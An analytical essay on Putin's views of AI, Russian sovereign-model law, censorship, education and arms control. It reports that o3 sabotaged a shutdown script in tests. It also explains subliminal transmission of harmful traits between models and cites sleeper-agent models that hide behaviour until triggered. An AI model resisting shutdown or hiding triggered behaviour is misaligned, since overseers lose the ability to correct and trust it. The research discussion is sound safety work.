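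Western firms have sometimes censored their own chatbots. *The Silence of the LLMs*, by Urman and Makhortykh, compared ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search showed the information. Its refusals broadly matched the guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, the Russian authorities had issued. Bard thus gave Russian users less criticism of their president than English speakers could get, the reverse of what Putin describes.

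Buyl's and Noels's teams both conclude that the public needs a choice of models from different places. This supports Putin's objection to a foreign monopoly, but it is also a reason not to replace that monopoly with a domestic one. Russian law now allows the government to move toward a domestic monopoly.

### Subliminal learning

In November 2026 Putin said that science had that year confirmed what had been only an intuition about foreign values, according to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026). He cited "subliminal learning", in which, he said, one language model can pass its peculiarities and preferences to another "with a similar architecture". The term comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues.

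In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce long lists of numbers, discarding any output that contained anything else. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the teacher had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code, its students gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmless questions, compared with almost none for students of a normal teacher.

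The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning they had the same trained parameters before any adaptation. Lists from an OpenAI model generally had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen, and vice versa. A simplified version of the paper's proof shows why. Suppose both models start from identical parameters and the teacher's then change by a small step *d*. Its outputs change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how outputs respond to parameters. A student that learns to copy those outputs by minimizing squared error moves in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is *d·JᵀJd*, which equals |*Jd*|², so it can't be negative. Whatever the subject of the data, copying the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's other traits or leaves it where it was. If the two start from different parameters, each has its own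 *J* and the guarantee no longer holds.

"Similar architecture" is therefore not quite the right condition, because two models can share an architecture, or design, and have entirely different parameters. In a small test with image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model with the teacher's design but different starting parameters did not pick up the teacher's skill. The study also contains evidence only about models that learn from other models, not about people, so it cannot confirm that an AI system changes the values of millions of users.

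### Is an adapted foreign model sovereign?

Several leading Russian models began as foreign ones. T-Bank built T-pro 2.0 on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and reworked its vocabulary for Cyrillic. Yandex started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of another Qwen model. Sberbank says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, although the design closely follows that of China's DeepSeek V3. Charter97 says leaks show that both GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI learned from Western and Chinese models, but it names no source. In the best-documented cases the foreign material is Chinese, which Putin does not mention when he warns about the West.

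| How a foreign model enters | Russian example | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How foreign values could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russians use it on the supplier's computers | ChatGPT through a foreign account | Yes, at once | Directly, in its answers |
| A developer adapts its parameters | T-pro 2.0, YandexGPT 5 Pro | No | Through the inherited parameters; further training changes some of them |
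| A developer trains a new model on its text | Alleged for GigaChat | No | Through what the text openly says; hidden traits are unlikely to pass |

Subliminal learning matters most when a developer adapts Qwen and then trains it on text from another version of Qwen. Filtering that text for unwanted opinions might not help, because Cloud and colleagues could not find the traits by inspecting the data. GigaChat's resemblance to DeepSeek should not expose it to hidden traits if Sberbank really started from fresh parameters.

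The law that the Duma passed on 8 July 2026 defines two categories of model. According to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency, a "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops at every stage and can reproduce in full, including its training. A "national" model may use foreign components, including other large models, if they have an open licence. Both kinds must store data and answer users from Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and pass a check against Russian law and traditional values. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. The government may then decide where only these models are allowed, though existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032.

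The national category is a retreat from the full cycle that Putin demanded in April. The earlier draft would have admitted only models that Russian citizens had built from Russian data. SecurityLab (2026) reports that Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and others warned that this would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% because, they said, all Russian systems use foreign components. These firms wanted looser rules, so they had reason to stress the cost, but the known origins of T-pro and YandexGPT support their point about foreign components. SecurityLab's sources expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

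The definition of a sovereign model that RAPSI reports covers the developer, the training process and the data centre, but not who made the chips. Anton Tkachev, a Duma deputy, told the defence ministry's channel Zvezda (2026) that every component of a sovereign model is Russian, starting with the hardware. By Tkachev's standard, a GigaChat model trained on Nvidia processors would not qualify as sovereign.

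Adapting an open-weight model protects Russia from being cut off by a foreign provider about as well as training one from scratch, and costs far less. It offers less protection against inherited values, and the official check may not make up for that. Checking a model's answers can catch open disagreement with the state's position, but *Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can behave well in tests and differently when a trigger appears. The check also tests for agreement with the state rather than accuracy, so a model could pass while denying the Bucha massacre, or fail for describing it correctly.

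## Danger, ethics and human control

Putin's arguments about world power and foreign values both favor building AI faster in Russia, but he has also warned about the technology for as long as he has spoken about it. He first did so in the 2017 school lesson, when he mentioned unpredictable dangers. In November 2019 he suggested that developers and companies draw up "a set of moral rules for interaction between humans and artificial intelligence", according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. He later warned about machines escaping control, people misusing them, job losses, weaker schooling and leaks of personal data.

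### Who controls whom

At the AI Journey conference in December 2020, Putin took up the question "Can machines stage an uprising?" but did not answer yes or no. In the Kremlin's English text, which CNA reprinted, he said that powerful AI implies self-learning machines, which he later described as constantly improving and solving any problem better than a person. He agreed that they bring risks and proposed addressing these with the laws and moral standards that people already apply elsewhere, including on the internet.

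He added that each person must decide how carefully to use AI, just as with nuclear energy. But states, not individuals, control nuclear energy. They license reactors, account for the fuel and admit international inspectors, so the comparison supports much stricter regulation than he proposed. The comparison also addresses careless use rather than an uprising, in which a machine would act against its users' wishes.

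Putin expected machines to "control people to a large extent", as many devices already do, but said that "in the final analysis, people must control these machines". The two kinds of control are compatible in simple cases, such as when a navigation app directs a driver who can still ignore it or switch it off. A machine that judges every question better than its supervisors is harder to overrule, because they cannot easily tell when it is wrong. Putin did not explain how people would keep control of such a machine.

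When Afina, a virtual assistant, asked Putin if an AI could ever be president, he said he hoped not, or at least "not yet", according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020). He said that AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that a president must sometimes make decisions on pensions or health care that look irrational but rest on history, culture and what citizens expect.

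Only part of this explains the words "not yet", because a better model could learn more about history and culture, but better engineering would not give it a soul. Putin did not use the argument from accountability. Voters can remove a president and courts can punish one, but neither sanction works on software, however capable it becomes.

Gref later said that a language model had written Afina's question. According to TASS's *Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*, GPT-3 proposed three questions, and the organisers used the one it had marked as its priority. Gref did not say whether he meant OpenAI's original GPT-3 or the Russian version that Sberbank had trained.

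Putin has become less sure that AI will remain subordinate to humans. In 2020 he said that it "will never replace humans". In December 2024, according to the Kremlin transcript, he agreed with an Indian expert that AI should help teachers rather than replace them, but added that this distinction would inevitably blur, possibly soon. By November 2026 he was saying that neural networks had become smarter and more cunning and were even trying to get round prohibitions, according to Vesti. Tests had already shown such behaviour. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

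His proposals have become more specific too. In November 2026, according to Kommersant, he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, already sign contracts and make payments. He wanted the law to define which steps they may not take without a person, and insurance to cover the liability of developers and of the services that use their systems. Unlike his answer in 2020, these proposals assign responsibility for checking what agents do and for paying when they cause harm. But an agent that gets around prohibitions could get around this one as well, so the legal limit also needs a technical safeguard, such as a bank refusing an agent's payment until the customer confirms it on a separate device.

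### Misuse

Putin's first warnings about misuse concerned terrorism. In September 2020 he told the UN General Assembly that digital technologies, like conventional weapons, can fall into the hands of radicals and extremists, according to Defense One's *Putin Urges AI Limits*. In November 2026 he warned more broadly that AI can multiply people's mistakes and ill intent as well as their abilities. He said the number of incidents involving AI was already growing several-fold worldwide, RIA Novosti reported.

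According to Vesti, he also said that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI, and he asked for better protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business. Neither report includes a figure or the specialists' names. A rise in incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much AI use has grown, since incidents would triple if use tripled and the risk of each use stayed the same.

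Russia is a suspected source of such attacks as well as a target. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands on infected government computers. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

### Jobs, schools and personal data

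Putin is fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. When Gref asked him in 2020 about work that AI would make redundant, he answered that "it has always been like that" in technological revolutions. He saw no need for strikes like those of "medieval England", by which he probably meant the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He said the answer was to plan ahead and retrain people. In 2023, according to Meduza, he said that AI might replace doctors' and teachers' assistants but not doctors and teachers themselves.

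The historical argument is incomplete because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people to move into. The self-learning AI that Putin described on the same day in 2020 would do any task better than a person, so it is unclear what people would retrain for. Even the milder forecast would mean losing a form of training, because many professionals learn their work as assistants.

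By November 2026 Putin was presenting AI's ability to save labour as a benefit. According to headlines in the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026), he said that AI could help Russia overcome its limited population and that everyone would have to learn to work with it. This suits Russia's situation, since unemployment was only a little over 2% in 2025 and employers were short of workers.

Education worries him more. In December 2024 he called the teacher "arguably the only person" able to get a young student interested in learning. He also welcomed a Sberbank experiment in which, Gref said, AI gave 7,000 teachers 20% more time for their classes. In 2025 he warned against overusing AI in education, and in 2026 he returned to the subject repeatedly:

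- In late August he told teachers and students at a Moscow teacher-training university that no technology would replace a teacher's living word, according to Uchitelskaya Gazeta (2026), a newspaper for teachers.
- On 5 October, Teachers' Day, he called for measures to stop AI from dividing society by intellect.
- At AI Journey in November he warned that thoughtless use of AI could degrade education, according to the news site RuNews24 (2026). He also said that the teacher's importance would grow "in the age of robots", as Izvestia (2026) reported.

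An experiment supports the warning about thoughtless use. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, let Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone sat unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

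Putin's statements on privacy mostly concern leaks. In 2020 he asked for a law giving developers access to state data, and said it must rule out leaks of personal information. In 2024 he stressed the protection of medical data, then in the same answer called for a digital health profile system covering all of Russia. Such a system would help doctors but also make a single leak far more damaging. In November 2026 he warned about the "shadow" use of AI at work, according to the magazine Profile (2026). The term usually refers to employees using AI tools without their employer's knowledge, which can expose confidential data to an outside company.

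On 1 October 2026 Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club that some experts fear people will use AI to make everyone alike. He said that such "digital totalitarianism" would be as much of a dead end as the totalitarian societies of the past, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026).

Russia under Putin has used AI against a peaceful critic. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and probably also to find and detain him. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

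### Why he rejects a ban

Putin made his main argument about AI risk twice in late 2023. At AI Journey on 24 November, he called a ban on developing AI "simply impossible", according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Journal. He said that if Russia banned something, others would develop it and Russia would fall behind.

Three weeks later, a student used AI to appear on screen as Putin's double during the president's year-end phone-in. The double asked whether Putin had many doubles, and how he viewed "the dangers that artificial intelligence and neural networks bring into our lives", as quoted in Al Arabiya's *Russia’s Putin faces speechless moment after being confronted with his AI ‘double’* (2023). After a rare hesitation, Putin said that only one person should look and speak like him. On the second question, he said "it's impossible to prevent it", so "we should head and lead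 the process", according to Business Insider's *Putin confronted with AI doppelgänger during rambling 4-hour press conference* (2023). He added, "Nobody knows where we shall end up."

Putin is right that a ban in Russia alone would achieve little, because it would hardly slow developers in the United States or China. But this leaves open whether countries could restrain AI together. Suppose each country would prefer that all hold back rather than all race, but would still choose to race whatever the others did. Unless an enforceable agreement changes that choice, they will all race, and each will get a result it likes less than joint restraint.

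The argument that "we cannot stop it", so "we should lead it", also needs support. A leading developer can make its own systems safer and may influence international standards, but it does not control its rivals' systems. If nobody knows where AI will lead, that is a reason for caution as well as speed.

Governments can also regulate AI without banning it, by requiring safety tests, licensing powerful systems or making developers pay for harm. Putin's proposals on agents and insurance are of this kind. In November 2026 he asked for effective protection against AI incidents but warned against "excessive bans" and attempts to block technology, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. Yet his government has blocked Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, and the July 2026 law lets it reserve some uses of AI for approved Russian models. His objection to bans therefore mainly concerns restraints on Russian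 developers.

### Waiting for the threat

In February 2024 Putin told Tucker Carlson that AI research could not be stopped, just as nobody could hide gunpowder from humanity. But he said governments would eventually negotiate joint regulation of AI, "when humanity feels a threat to itself", and suggested the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War as a guide, according to RTÉ's *War and peace*.

Putin opposed a ban on AI but expected states to regulate it, and the two positions are consistent. Leading first might help Russia negotiate later, since the United States and the Soviet Union made treaties because each had weapons the other wanted to limit. But racing makes agreement harder. If every government tries to lead until it feels threatened, the threat arrives sooner, and the leading country has the least reason to accept limits.

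Nuclear treaties also depended on objects that the other side could count. Satellites could detect missile silos and bombers, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year. A trained AI model is harder to count because it is a file that its holder can copy and hide.

Training the most powerful models is easier to monitor, and the nuclear comparison works reasonably well for future training. Training them takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could track the chips somewhat as they track uranium. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so any limit on computing would have to fall over time. The comparison works badly for open-weight models that people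 have already downloaded, because a limit on computing would do nothing about them.

Fear did help to produce nuclear arms agreements, as Putin suggested, but only after the danger had become extreme. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed their first ban on most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. The first limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles came in 1972, when the two countries already had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

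The delay could be worse with AI, because if the threat is a system that escapes human control, the event that persuades governments to act might be irreversible. Waiting has some merit, since early rules may target the wrong danger and governments rarely accept burdensome limits without evidence. While they wait, governments could agree on warning signs and test inspection methods. Putin himself said in 2020 that people should "think in advance of ways to neutralise" the risks.

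His record on arms control makes the offer to negotiate less convincing. In February 2023, a year before the interview, he suspended Russia's participation in New START, which expired in February 2026. The United States had also abandoned major arms treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, so neither country has much reason to trust the other to keep a new agreement.

### Voluntary rules and autonomous weapons

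Putin's 2019 request for moral rules led to an AI ethics code, which the AI Alliance helped to write and leading Russian companies and research institutions signed in October 2021. Under the code, a person or organisation must always answer for the consequences of using AI, and developers should not hand moral choices to a machine. By December 2024, Gref said, all of the Alliance's more than 800 member companies had signed. The code is voluntary, carries no fines and applies only to civilian AI.

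Putin also asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on proposals for rules on AI agents and submit them to the government. These organisations understand the technology, but they have an interest in limiting their own obligations.

Russia's AI ethics code does not cover military uses, and Russia has resisted binding international rules on them. In his 2020 UN speech, Putin asked member states to seek regulation of AI that would support military and technological security as well as law and morality. Yet Russian diplomats were then arguing that it was too early to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Defense One noted that Russia did support "meaningful human control" over such weapons in the future. Russia has since said that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide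 how to exercise that control.

Russia has also opposed efforts to widen the discussion of autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to four to ask the secretary-general to collect states' views on them. Russia voted against, with Belarus, India and Mali. A year later 166 countries voted to hold consultations in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russia opposed the 2025 resolution too, as did the United States.

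Russian diplomats say these talks belong in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so Russia can block any rule it dislikes. At Valdai in October 2026, Putin nevertheless said that people must understand the consequences of technical progress, including its military uses, and mentioned a recorded case of an AI making a decision by itself.
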